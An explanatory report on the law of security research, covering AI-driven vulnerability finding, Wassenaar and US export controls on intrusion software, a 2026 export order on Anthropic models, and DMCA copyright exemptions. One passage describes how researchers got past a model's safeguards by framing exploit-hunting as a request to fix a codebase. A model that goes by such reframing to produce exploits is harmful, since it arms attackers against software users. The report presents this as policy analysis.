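Although the number of flaws researchers are holding back is unknown, Park and Thomas argue that AI tools have made each one more dangerous because the tools find flaws much faster than before. If an attacker with such a tool can find the same flaw, a researcher's silence does little to protect users, and the vendor loses a chance to repair the flaw first.

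Their example is the AI company Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software. As of May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and 97 of those flaws had patches, according to dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects and 629 patches. The share of flaws with patches had risen from about 6% to 12%, but the number without patches had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

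These figures are Anthropic's own and probably overstate the backlog somewhat. The company sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms, and it may miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, also pointed out that most of the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws still lay ahead. That period has since passed for the flaws reported by then, so it no longer explains the backlog among them. But the company also described a shortage of people to check, report and repair flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

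Anthropic now also has a stockpile of unreported findings, though because of limited capacity rather than fear of a lawsuit. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of its findings as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through that process. A maintainer with hundreds of unread reports may take a long time to get to another, even if its author has no legal worries. Legal protection for researchers would therefore help most where a vendor has the staff to act on their findings.

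Anthropic's numbers also come from code that anyone may download and study on their own computer. Hacking law is most likely to deter research on live services on other people's servers, and the numbers are not evidence that AI can replace that research. Someone who pointed an AI tool at the electricity company's website would face the same question about authorization as the customer who changed a digit by hand. If the tool tried thousands of account numbers before anyone stopped it, its user's conduct would be closer to Auernheimer's than to the customer's.

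## The 2013 Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

A researcher who tests only devices she owns faces little legal risk under most hacking laws, but export rules may still require her to get a government license before she shares what she learns with someone abroad. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added items connected with "intrusion software" to their control lists, aiming at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. Security researchers soon objected that the wording also covered many of the tools and explanations they exchange to get flaws fixed.

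### How a list becomes law

The Arrangement had 41 members in 2015, including the United States, Britain and Russia. They drew up their first lists in 1996 and revise them every year. Each change needs consensus, and the members approve the year's changes at a meeting in December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The bureau (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

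Exporters have to follow a change to the Wassenaar control lists only once their own government has put it into law, which members commit to doing as soon as possible. Companies can still export a listed item, but they have to apply for a license, which officials can grant or refuse.

The European Union adopted the 2013 changes well before the United States proposed to. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1382/2014* (2014), dated October 22, is binding in every member state, and the new rules took effect at the start of 2015 (EFF, 2015). According to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015), BIS had planned to publish a proposal in September 2014 but did so only on May 20, 2015, and left the disputed definition unchanged. In the meantime, the new entries applied to spyware makers in Germany but not in the United States, although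 many American products already needed a license because they contained encryption.

### Why governments targeted spyware

Britain proposed the entries on intrusion software. France proposed a companion entry on systems that monitor internet traffic on a national scale, after evidence emerged that the French company Amesys had supplied such a system to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya.

The British proposal was meant to cover products such as FinFisher, spyware sold to police and intelligence agencies. Attackers allegedly used it against 77 computers in Bahrain, including some belonging to human rights lawyers, activists and politicians, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015). Privacy International is a British charity that campaigns against government surveillance.

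Internal documents leaked in July 2015 showed that Hacking Team, FinFisher's Italian competitor, had customers in some 45 countries, including Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. They also showed that the company had faced no export restrictions before the new controls, as Privacy International (2018) pointed out in a comment it sent to BIS the same month and later posted online.

Both companies sold services along with their software. Collin Anderson reviewed their leaked manuals and price lists in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*. FinFisher charged at least €1,170 for each device a customer wanted to spy on, and it offered training, updates and on-site maintenance. One of its products, installed in an internet provider's network, inserted spyware into ordinary files as people downloaded them. Anderson thought customers'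 dependence on the seller made spyware easier to control than most goods, because a vendor that keeps servicing its product can tell who is using it and where.

### The definition

Under the Wassenaar definition, a program is intrusion software if it meets two conditions:

1. Someone specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". These are techniques for running code safely. One example is sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the system. Another is address space layout randomization (ASLR), which puts a program's parts at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker cannot easily find them.
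2. It extracts data from a device or changes data on it, or it modifies a program's "standard execution path" so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

The members excluded three groups of products. The first consists of reverse-engineering tools, debuggers (which programmers use to examine running software) and hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine). The second is digital rights management software, which enforces copyright restrictions. The third is software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover their property.

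Apart from that last exclusion, the definition does not depend on whether the device's owner consented. A signed contract may protect a tester from hacking laws, but the program she uses on her client's network can still count as intrusion software.

### What the members controlled

The members did not put intrusion software itself on the list. They controlled the things used to make and run it, under three new entries:

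| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed for the same purposes |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software |

John King, a British export official, explained this design in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). He said that every piece of intrusion software is different, and that if the members had controlled it directly, taking any infected computer abroad could have been an export violation. A traveler with spyware on her phone might have broken the law by crossing a border. Officials involved in the drafting also wanted researchers and antivirus companies to be able to keep exchanging malware samples.

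"Technology" here means know-how, such as design plans, technical data and training. The older general entries extend the controls to software for developing the controlled items and to know-how for producing or using them.

The main exemptions are in two general notes to the lists. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain, which here means software that anyone may pass on without restriction. It also exempts software that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help from the supplier. The General Technology Note exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, which the lists define as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

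### A console, a testing framework and a written explanation

Hacking Team's product, Remote Control System, consists of a hidden program on the target's device and a console on the operator's computer. The hidden program is intrusion software because it avoids antivirus software and collects data, but the new entries do not control intrusion software on its own. The console lists infected devices, displays the collected data, and helps to create and configure new copies of the hidden program. It therefore falls under entry 4.D.4, which covers software for operating and generating intrusion software. It is not exempt under the General Software Note, because Hacking Team sells only to governments and its customers need substantial support. The console therefore needs an export license, and Anderson reaches the same conclusion about FinFisher's equivalent.

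Metasploit is a framework for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find out how well it holds up, and it can generate exploits for them. An exploit that gets past ASLR and makes a program run the tester's instructions is intrusion software, so a framework built to produce such exploits falls under 4.D.4 for the same reason as the spyware console. Metasploit is exempt only because it is open source and anyone can download it. A commercial framework is not exempt if its maker sells only to customers it has checked, since those sales are not "without restriction". King listed penetration-testing software as controlled but open-source versions as uncontrolled.

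The exemption treats a cautious vendor worse than a careless one. Anderson notes that makers of testing tools can lose it if they sell only to security professionals to prevent misuse. Blackshades, a $40 program for spying on other people's computers, is exempt by his reading because its sellers offered it to anyone online. State-affiliated attackers have used Blackshades against dissidents.

The written explanation is the hardest case. Suppose a researcher in London finds a new flaw in a phone and writes to its manufacturer in South Korea, explaining how to defeat the phone's memory protections and run an outsider's code. Her report is not software, so 4.D.4 does not apply. But it explains how to build an exploit that meets the definition of intrusion software, and "development" covers every stage before serial production, including design and prototype testing, so the report falls under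 4.E.1.c unless an exemption applies. It is not in the public domain, because she is waiting for the manufacturer to fix the flaw, and it is probably not basic research, because she wrote it for a practical purpose. She might therefore need a license to send the report, even though she would not need one to send the finished exploit.

British and American officials read the entry in much this way. British guidance from 2015 treated research as controlled if it explained how to defeat countermeasures and execute outside instructions, according to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*. BIS said that under its own proposal, researchers could send exploit code freely, but any accompanying information for developing intrusion software might be controlled. It also said the rules would not apply to information sent to a software maker on the understanding that it would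 be published. That exception would help the researcher in London if American rules applied to her and she planned to publish, but not someone who had agreed to keep the details private because the affected equipment could not be updated.

The exemption for public information is therefore poorly suited to coordinated disclosure. A researcher who posts everything online at once needs no license, but one who first reports privately, as vendors ask, may need one. The British authorities aimed to decide most applications within 20 days. Tom Cross, the chief technology officer of a security startup, told iTnews that this was much too slow when new flaws were appearing every week.

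The British guidance exempted explanations whose only outcome was to start the computer's calculator, which researchers often do to show harmlessly that an exploit works. Cross objected that starting the calculator also means running externally supplied instructions. An explanation detailed enough to open a calculator usually gives an attacker most of the information needed to run something more harmful.

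### Defensive tools inside the definition

In October 2014, before the EU acted, the computer scientist Sergey Bratus and three colleagues warned about the wording in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014). They supported the aim of protecting dissidents but compared the controls to American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. Federal investigators in that decade investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years for exporting munitions without a license.

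Malware sandboxes are among the clearest examples of defensive tools that fit the entries. Defenders use them to run captured spyware in isolation and see what it does. The spyware is intrusion software, and the sandbox is built to operate and communicate with it, both of which the entries cover. Bratus (2015) adds that most antivirus engines contain a sandbox. An openly sold product could use the general exemption, but a company's private tool could not.

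Another example is a program that Cisco released for victims of the Teslacrypt ransomware. It defeated the ransomware's protections, extracted the decryption key and let people recover their files. Bratus also cites research on generating exploits automatically, which software makers can use to learn which of their many bugs are dangerous. Startups in this field often share their methods only under confidentiality agreements, so the exemption for public information does not help them.

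Some of the earlier examples are less convincing. Bratus and colleagues wrote that Detours, a Microsoft library for intercepting and changing what a program does, "squarely fits" the definition. Detours does alter execution paths, but intrusion software must also be designed to avoid detection or defeat protections, and Microsoft promotes the library for other purposes. They said much the same of BlackICE, an early personal firewall that installed itself by modifying Windows, but Anderson puts it outside the definition. Bratus and colleagues have a stronger case with tools that patch a running server. Such a tool has to find the memory locations that ASLR has hidden, so it arguably defeats a countermeasure to make a repair.

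They read "defeat" broadly, but the word causes trouble even when read narrowly, because ordinary testing includes getting past protections. If ASLR already stops attackers from using a flaw, the vendor has little reason to fix it quickly. A tester who wants it fixed has to show that it can still be exploited with the protections switched on, and an exploit that shows this is likely to meet the definition. The definition is therefore more likely to cover the most useful findings than the trivial ones.

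Bratus also objected to the phrase "standard execution path". *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) argues that a program's standard behavior is the behavior its developers intended, which nobody can reliably work out from the code. Developers sometimes disagree about whether something is a flaw or a feature. The phrase therefore depends on intent, although the members had tried to describe only what software does and not what people want from it. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in a later academic review, also found many ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons rigorously.

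Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software designed to send out data that it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. This definition is closer to what makes spyware objectionable, and it would exempt a tester working with the client's consent. But the proposal also excludes data that a system passes on as part of its "routine and expected behavior", and to decide what behavior is expected, someone must again judge what the designers intended.

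### Privacy International's reply

Privacy International argued that researchers had misread the controls. In its 2015 analysis, it wrote that the controls did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits, and that nobody would need a license to report a flaw. British and American officials had told it the same. Its earlier article, *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, explained that an exploit was not "specially designed" to deliver spyware just because it might be useful for doing so.

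The text of the controls supports the view that a finished exploit is not controlled. An exploit may be intrusion software, but the members left intrusion software itself off the list, and the entry for generating it does not cover the output. Anderson also concluded that the controls did not cover the market in exploits, and urged governments not to extend them to it. Vupen, a company that sold exploits to governments, claimed that exploits did need licenses, but did not answer Privacy International's letters asking why.

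The reply is much weaker for research, because researchers share explanations as well as code. Privacy International itself wrote that the exploits used in products such as FinFisher "might fall under" 4.E.1.c. In its July 2015 comment to BIS, the group conceded that the American proposal would require a license for anyone who drew up a plan for a qualifying exploit and sent it to a foreign company, and for sellers of some closed-source testing tools. It expected the burden to fall mainly on independent researchers and private companies, since universities could more easily rely on the exemptions for published and fundamental research. The group still wanted spyware controlled, but it now asked for explicit protection for research and for rules that depended partly on who would use a product and why.

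The controls reached some of the companies they were meant for. Hacking Team said it was complying with them, and the German authorities confirmed receiving applications to export spyware. Privacy International did not report how many of those applications the authorities refused.

In July 2015, according to iTnews, a British researcher left details of his exploits out of an academic paper for fear of breaking the Wassenaar rules. Publishing the details would probably have been lawful, because the rules exempt information in the public domain.

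## The 2015 US export proposal and the rules that replaced it

On May 20, 2015, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed export controls on intrusion software that were stricter than the Wassenaar Arrangement required. The proposal never took effect because researchers and companies objected so strongly that the government renegotiated the international text instead. The rules it adopted in 2021 and 2022 let people report flaws to most vendors abroad without a license.

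### What BIS proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring a license to export the newly controlled tools and know-how to any country except Canada. US export rules normally include exceptions that let people export a listed item without a license if they meet set conditions. BIS proposed to withhold nearly all of these exceptions, apart from some for exports to or on behalf of the US government.

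BIS also proposed to drop the Wassenaar exemption for off-the-shelf software for these tools. Many testing tools contain encryption, and exporters could already send most encryption products abroad under a broad exception. BIS wanted to move such tools into the new category, where the exception did not apply, but still require exporters to complete the separate encryption review. Published software and information remained free of controls.

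The control on know-how would also have affected people who never sent anything abroad. US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. BIS said the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". An engineer in Boston could therefore have needed a license to explain an unpublished exploit technique to an Indian colleague in the same office.

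Sergey Bratus, who had warned about the Wassenaar wording in 2014, led graduate students at Dartmouth College, many of them foreign nationals. His group had studied the security of electricity-grid devices that it could get only by signing a confidentiality agreement, so the exemption for published information would not have helped. Bratus told BIS that the rule would heavily burden such work and might cut off his access to the information he needed. BIS had asked companies how many deemed-export licenses they would need, and it admitted it did not know how the rule would affect business.

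BIS promised to treat some applications favorably, including those for exports to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to contractual partners in listed friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would decide other applications case by case, considering human rights among other factors. An independent researcher reporting a flaw to a foreign company usually has no contract with it and would not have qualified for favorable treatment.

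### Zero-days and rootkits

BIS planned to deny export licenses by default for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no patch, usually because the vendor does not know about it. A rootkit hides inside a system and keeps control of it. Applicants would have had to either explain how they had kept these capabilities out of a product or state that it had them. They would also have had to hand over the relevant source code if BIS asked.

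BIS reasoned that such features were more likely in offensive products. That may be true of spyware, but a penetration-testing framework is useful partly because testers can add new exploits to it. If a tester adds an exploit for an unpatched flaw, the framework arguably supports a zero-day.

Bratus objected that "zero-day" and "rootkit" are both jargon. "Zero-day" can mean unknown to the vendor, to one victim's defenders or to the scientific literature, and every finding worth publishing is a zero-day in the last sense. Defensive products, including Kaspersky's antivirus software, have also used rootkit techniques, because a program that monitors for intruders may need to intercept operating system activity.

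BIS answered in an FAQ that a zero-day exploit would not itself need a license and that the presumption concerned tools for delivering one. It did not expect "many, or any" applications for such tools. But the presumption in the proposed regulation also covered controlled know-how, and Bratus argued that a good explanation of an unknown flaw gives its reader the capability to exploit it.

### Delays across borders

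Bratus objected to BIS's position that researchers could send a foreign vendor an exploit freely but might need a license to send an unpublished explanation of it. Without the explanation, the vendor would have to work out the flaw for itself, and might release a patch that blocked only the sample exploit without fixing the underlying weakness. He pointed to entries in the public CVE catalog of vulnerabilities where a vendor first rated a flaw as minor and raised the rating to critical only after several exchanges with the researcher.

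BIS confirmed that companies with offices in several countries would get no exception for internal transfers. Iván Arce, a co-founder of the testing company Core Security, gave Bratus an example. An American company owns Canvas, a commercial testing tool, and an administrator at its foreign subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. Headquarters can apply for a license to send her the tool, which might take days or weeks while attackers are already using the flaw. It can instead run the test from the United States, but that would probably mean relaxing some of the subsidiary's defenses and might still require a license.

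BIS expected to issue licenses that would each cover many exports. A large company that obtained one in advance could have avoided much of this delay. But BIS mentioned these licenses only in its explanation of the rule, and the regulation itself did not guarantee them. BIS estimated that an application would take 58 minutes to complete, not counting the wait for a decision. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses.

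The proposal would also have caused problems for researchers who teach. BIS said that anyone could freely present information at an open conference. But conference speakers often teach paid private courses that last several days and cover much more than their public talks. A trainer who admitted a foreign student to one of these courses might have exported controlled technology, even if the course took place in the United States.

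### Vague terms

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) argued that the proposal was probably unconstitutional because it was a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. The group relied on a 1999 Ninth Circuit ruling in favor of Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had challenged export limits on encryption source code. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, so it was a weak precedent.

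The group's complaint about vagueness was stronger. Breaking export rules can be a crime, and a criminal rule that affects speech has to be clear to a person of ordinary intelligence. BIS needed a 32-question FAQ to explain its proposal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation misread the proposal, thinking BIS clearly did not intend to control penetration-testing frameworks, although BIS had listed penetration-testing products that use intrusion software among the controlled items.

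The group asked BIS to control particular users and uses instead of a type of technology, and to take the problem back to the Wassenaar members because much of the unclear wording came from them.

### Back to Wassenaar

BIS received nearly 300 comments by the July 2015 deadline and soon said it would revise the proposal. A bipartisan group of 125 House members wrote to the White House in December 2015 with concerns about the effect on cybersecurity. Rewriting the American rule could not fix every problem, because the United States had committed to the Wassenaar definitions. In early 2016, the Commerce Department announced that it would ask the other Wassenaar members to remove the control on know-how.

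The members did not agree to this at their December 2016 meeting. A year later they kept the control but exempted two activities:

- Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it, or analyzing it with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix.
- Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

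They also narrowed the entries on tools, which now refer to the "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating or communicating with it. This is better for malware sandboxes, which do not direct captured spyware against anyone.

The disclosure exemption covers the contact that matters most for fixing a flaw, but it does not cover two researchers comparing techniques when neither is responsible for the repair. Bratus had said that security research depends on such exchanges, and American researchers now have to rely on a license exception for them.

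### License Exception ACE

BIS issued the revised controls as an interim rule in October 2021, effective March 7, 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. It issued a final version in May 2022. The new License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) permits exports of the controlled tools and know-how to most of the world. Penetration-testing tools classified as encryption products stay in the encryption category, reversing the 2015 plan.

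BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D covers countries that raise concerns about national security or weapons proliferation, or that are under arms embargoes. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the government's online edition of the rule, makes the exception depend mainly on who receives the item:

| Recipient | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed or sanctioned country (groups E:1 and E:2), or a national of one in the United States | No |
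| A government body of a group D country, or anyone acting for one | No, with two narrow exceptions |
| A private person or company in a D:1 or D:5 country, such as China | Only for US subsidiaries, banks, insurers and medical institutions, or for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A private national of a D:1 or D:5 country who is in the United States | Yes |
| Anyone else | Yes |

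The two exceptions in the second row applied only to Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan in 2022, according to Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022). Police and courts there may receive digital traces of an attack on certain private organizations to investigate it. National incident response teams may receive controlled items to respond to incidents, handle disclosures or help with investigations.

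BIS's broad definition of a government recipient includes state research institutes, as well as telecom companies and other utilities in which a government holds at least 25 percent of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. A researcher who wants to send a controlled testing tool to a phone company in a group D country therefore has to find out who owns the company. She can send an explanation of a flaw more easily, because know-how shared for vulnerability disclosure is not controlled. That exclusion does not cover tools, even if she sends one to help the company fix the flaw.

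Nobody may use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system without authorization from its owner, operator or administrator. In May 2022, BIS added a similar limit to the encryption exception to keep exporters from getting around this one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity*.

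This condition is aimed at spyware and protects testers who have a client's permission, but it is less helpful for independent research on live services. An American who knows that a colleague in France will test a bank's server without the bank's consent cannot use ACE to send her a controlled tool, even if she intends to report whatever she finds. The CFAA raises the same problem, since good intentions do not replace authorization there either.

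### One explanation, two recipients

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds an unpatched flaw in a Japanese company's routers. She writes a working exploit and an explanation of how to build it to defeat the routers' memory protections. She sends both files to the manufacturer and agrees not to publish them, because many of the routers cannot be updated. Later, she sends both files to a friend in China, an independent researcher who is curious about the technique.

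Under the 2015 proposal, she could have sent the exploit to both of them without a license. She would have needed a license to send the explanation to Japan, because only Canada was exempt and she did not plan to publish it. Since she had no contract with the manufacturer, BIS would have had no reason to favor her application, and it might have presumed denial because the flaw was unpatched. Her friend in China would also have had to wait for a license, and her chances of getting one would have been little better.

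She can still send the exploit without a license under the current rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that unpublished exploits are not controlled cybersecurity items, although sanctions and other general restrictions still apply. She can now also send the explanation to Japan without a license, whether or not she plans to publish it, because she is reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it.

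She needs a license to send the explanation to China. Her friend is not responsible for fixing the router, so sending it to him is not vulnerability disclosure. ACE does not cover a private individual in China who is merely curious. If he maintained the faulty code and needed the explanation to write a patch, she could send it without a license. She could also explain the technique to him in person if he were visiting Boston, provided he was not acting for a government and she had no reason to expect misuse.

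The current rule solves the problem that most damaged coordinated disclosure. But it still controls an explanation more strictly than a working exploit, and a researcher can avoid needing a license by publishing the explanation to everyone, including readers in China.

### What the controls actually did to research

Most of the harm critics described in 2015 was a prediction about a rule that never took effect. Google never had to apply for the tens of thousands of licenses, and no subsidiary waited weeks for Canvas because of the proposal. The objections deserve weight as forecasts because they were based on a close reading of the text and on BIS's own answers, but they are not evidence that research was lost.

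The documented cases come from countries that had already adopted the Wassenaar controls. In Britain, an ethics board at Northumbria University censored a dissertation by Grant Wilcox, a student, because it thought the work might fall under the controls. The Electronic Frontier Foundation did not believe the controls required the censorship. Wilcox is probably the British researcher in the iTnews report, although in that account the researcher cut the exploit details himself.

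HP reportedly withdrew from running a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo in November 2015 because export and import licenses were hard to get. Contestants demonstrate new exploits for prize money, and the organizers pass the flaws to the vendors to be fixed. If the reports are right, licensing deterred even a large company with its own export lawyers. Japan had adopted the 2013 Wassenaar controls and the United States had not, so the withdrawal is better evidence about those controls than about the American proposal. Trend Micro, which had bought HP's contest team, brought the contest back to Tokyo in 2016.

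The effect of the current American rule is unknown. Export law was not among the main legal risks that Park and Thomas's interviewees described, which suggests it worries researchers less than contracts or the CFAA. Another possible reason is that few of them knew the rules applied to conversations with colleagues.

### Did the controls reduce spyware sales?

There is little evidence that the export controls reduced spyware sales. Some sellers applied to German authorities for permission, but the applications don't show how many sales the authorities stopped. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without an export license. The controls gave prosecutors a law to enforce, but the company had allegedly been able to ignore it for a time.

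Spyware makers can also work from countries outside the Arrangement. NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, is based in Israel, which is not a member but has its own licensing system. Even in member countries, a license requirement helps dissidents only if officials refuse sales to governments that would spy on them. Measuring the effect would require each country's figures for license applications, refusals and completed sales before and after 2015. Spyware companies keep their sales secret, and if one company's exports fell, its customers might only have switched to another.

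### Export controls on AI models

As of August 6, 2026, BIS had not amended ACE since May 2022, according to the eCFR. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which does not change the controls on intrusion software. It also removed a 2025 control on the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

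The government had used export law more directly on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

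The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to look for software flaws and write exploits, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them too.

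Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the finding. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reported that at least one security researcher who saw the work also considered it defensive research. The government did not publish the letter, so outsiders could not compare its reasons with Anthropic's account.

The order was broader in some respects than the 2015 proposal, which had exempted Canada and did not cover finished exploits. Its legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence, although its order applied to every foreign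 person. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

On June 26, the department let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it shut out defenders along with everyone else. Researchers had two months to object in 2015 before a rule could affect them, whereas Anthropic had to comply at once with the 2026 order, which it received at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

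Anthropic also added safeguards that block the Amazon researchers' method in most cases. The company admitted that these may mistakenly block harmless requests more often. Someone who asks Fable to check their own code for flaws may now get an answer from a weaker model, because an automated filter cannot easily distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's.

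## The copyright research exemption and company promises not to sue

A researcher who buys a router, tests it at home and tells nobody abroad about it faces little risk under the CFAA or export rules, but she may still break copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. A temporary exemption has covered much security research since 2015. Some companies have also promised not to sue people who test their systems, including live services that the exemption covers only with the operator's permission.

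### How testing a router can break copyright law

Manufacturers often encrypt the software in their devices. To look for flaws in it, a researcher may have to extract a key from the device's memory and decrypt the code. Section 1201 defines circumvention as decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding or disabling a lock, without the copyright owner's authority. The lock must "effectively" control access, but Park and Albert warn that courts have counted as effective even locks that security experts would consider useless.

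Copyright law normally allows fair use, which covers some copying for purposes such as research and criticism. Park and Albert think it would protect most copying of software for security research. But most courts do not accept fair use as a defense to circumvention, so a researcher can be liable for bypassing a software lock even if fair use allowed her to copy the code it protects.

Section 1201 and the CFAA prohibit different things. The researcher who logged in to a clinic's server with the default password "admin" risked violating the CFAA, but several courts have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention under section 1201. At least one California court disagreed. The router's owner can use the device as she likes, but section 1201 may prohibit her from decrypting its software. It does not prohibit watching the messages the router sends, or working out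 how to get past a lock without actually getting past it.

A copyright owner can sue over circumvention, but circumvention is a crime only if someone does it willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A paid tester could meet those conditions, although the people prosecuted have generally been sellers of circumvention technology. A separate part of section 1201 forbids supplying others with technology designed mainly for circumvention, which can be a problem for researchers who want to share their tools.

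### The music watermark paper

In September 2000, a music and technology consortium called the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) invited the public to attack technologies it was considering for protecting music. Four of these technologies were watermarks, signals hidden in a recording that a player could check before allowing copying. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, led a team that reported defeating all four. To be eligible for the prize money, the team would have had to keep its methods confidential. It gave up that chance and wrote a paper for an academic workshop in Pittsburgh.

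On April 9, 2001, Matthew Oppenheim, the secretary of the SDMI Foundation, wrote to Felten urging him to withdraw the paper. The foundation's *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter* (2001) acknowledged that Felten did not intend to do anything illegal but warned that disclosure "could be the subject of a DMCA action", according to a copy on the Interesting People mailing list. Oppenheim also sent the letter to Princeton's top lawyer, Felten's department head, the workshop's program chair and the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the chair worked. Even if Felten had been willing to risk a lawsuit, any of them could have decided that the paper was not worth the trouble.

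The team withdrew the paper. On April 26, Felten (2001) told the workshop that the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the SDMI Foundation and the watermark company Verance had all threatened to sue. Verance had a real interest in secrecy, because music publishers had already licensed its watermark for commercial use, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. A company cannot repair the watermark on discs it has already sold. But publishers deciding whether to pay for the watermark needed to know that a university team could remove it.

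After the withdrawal, Oppenheim said the foundation had never intended to sue. Felten's team nevertheless asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that it could publish, and EFF (2001) named the RIAA and the foundation among the defendants in its amended complaint. The industry dropped its objections, and the team presented the paper at a conference in August. In November, the judge dismissed the case because there was no longer a live dispute, so the ruling did not settle whether the DMCA can prohibit a scientific paper.

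The foundation's online agreement let people attack the samples, but the foundation said it did not allow Felten to publish. Companies that invite security research today can likewise allow researchers to test a product without allowing them to discuss the results.

### Asking for an exemption every three years

Congress included permanent exemptions for security testing and encryption research, but both are narrow. The security testing exemption requires permission from the computer's owner or operator. The encryption research exemption requires a good-faith effort to get permission, and some lawyers think it covers only encryption that protects media from copying. Park and Albert report that no defendant has successfully used either exemption in court.

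Congress also created a way to add temporary exemptions. Every three years, people petition the U.S. Copyright Office, supporters and opponents submit evidence, and the head of the office recommends which exemptions to grant. The Librarian of Congress then issues the rules. Supporters must show that section 1201 is hurting lawful uses of a type of work, or probably will in the next three years. Each exemption expires unless the Librarian renews it.

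The first exemptions for security research each covered one type of product, so they didn't help people who found flaws in others, such as cars or baby monitors. In 2005, Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG music CDs created security holes in customers' computers. He delayed publishing for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA, according to EFF's *Unintended Consequences*. The Librarian approved an exemption for such CDs in 2006 and another for certain video games in 2010.

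The broader exemption dates from 2015:

| Year | What researchers could test | Main conditions and changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Lawfully acquired consumer devices, voting machines and motorized land vehicles; implantable medical devices and their personal monitors, if no patient would use them | Research had to take place in a "controlled environment" and break no other law. Except for voting machines, it could not begin for a year |
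| 2018 | Any lawfully acquired device; other computers and networks with the owner's or operator's permission | The Librarian removed the list of devices and the word "controlled" |
| 2021 | Same as in 2018 | The Librarian removed the condition that research break no other law |
| 2024 | Same as in 2018 | The Librarian renewed the exemption |

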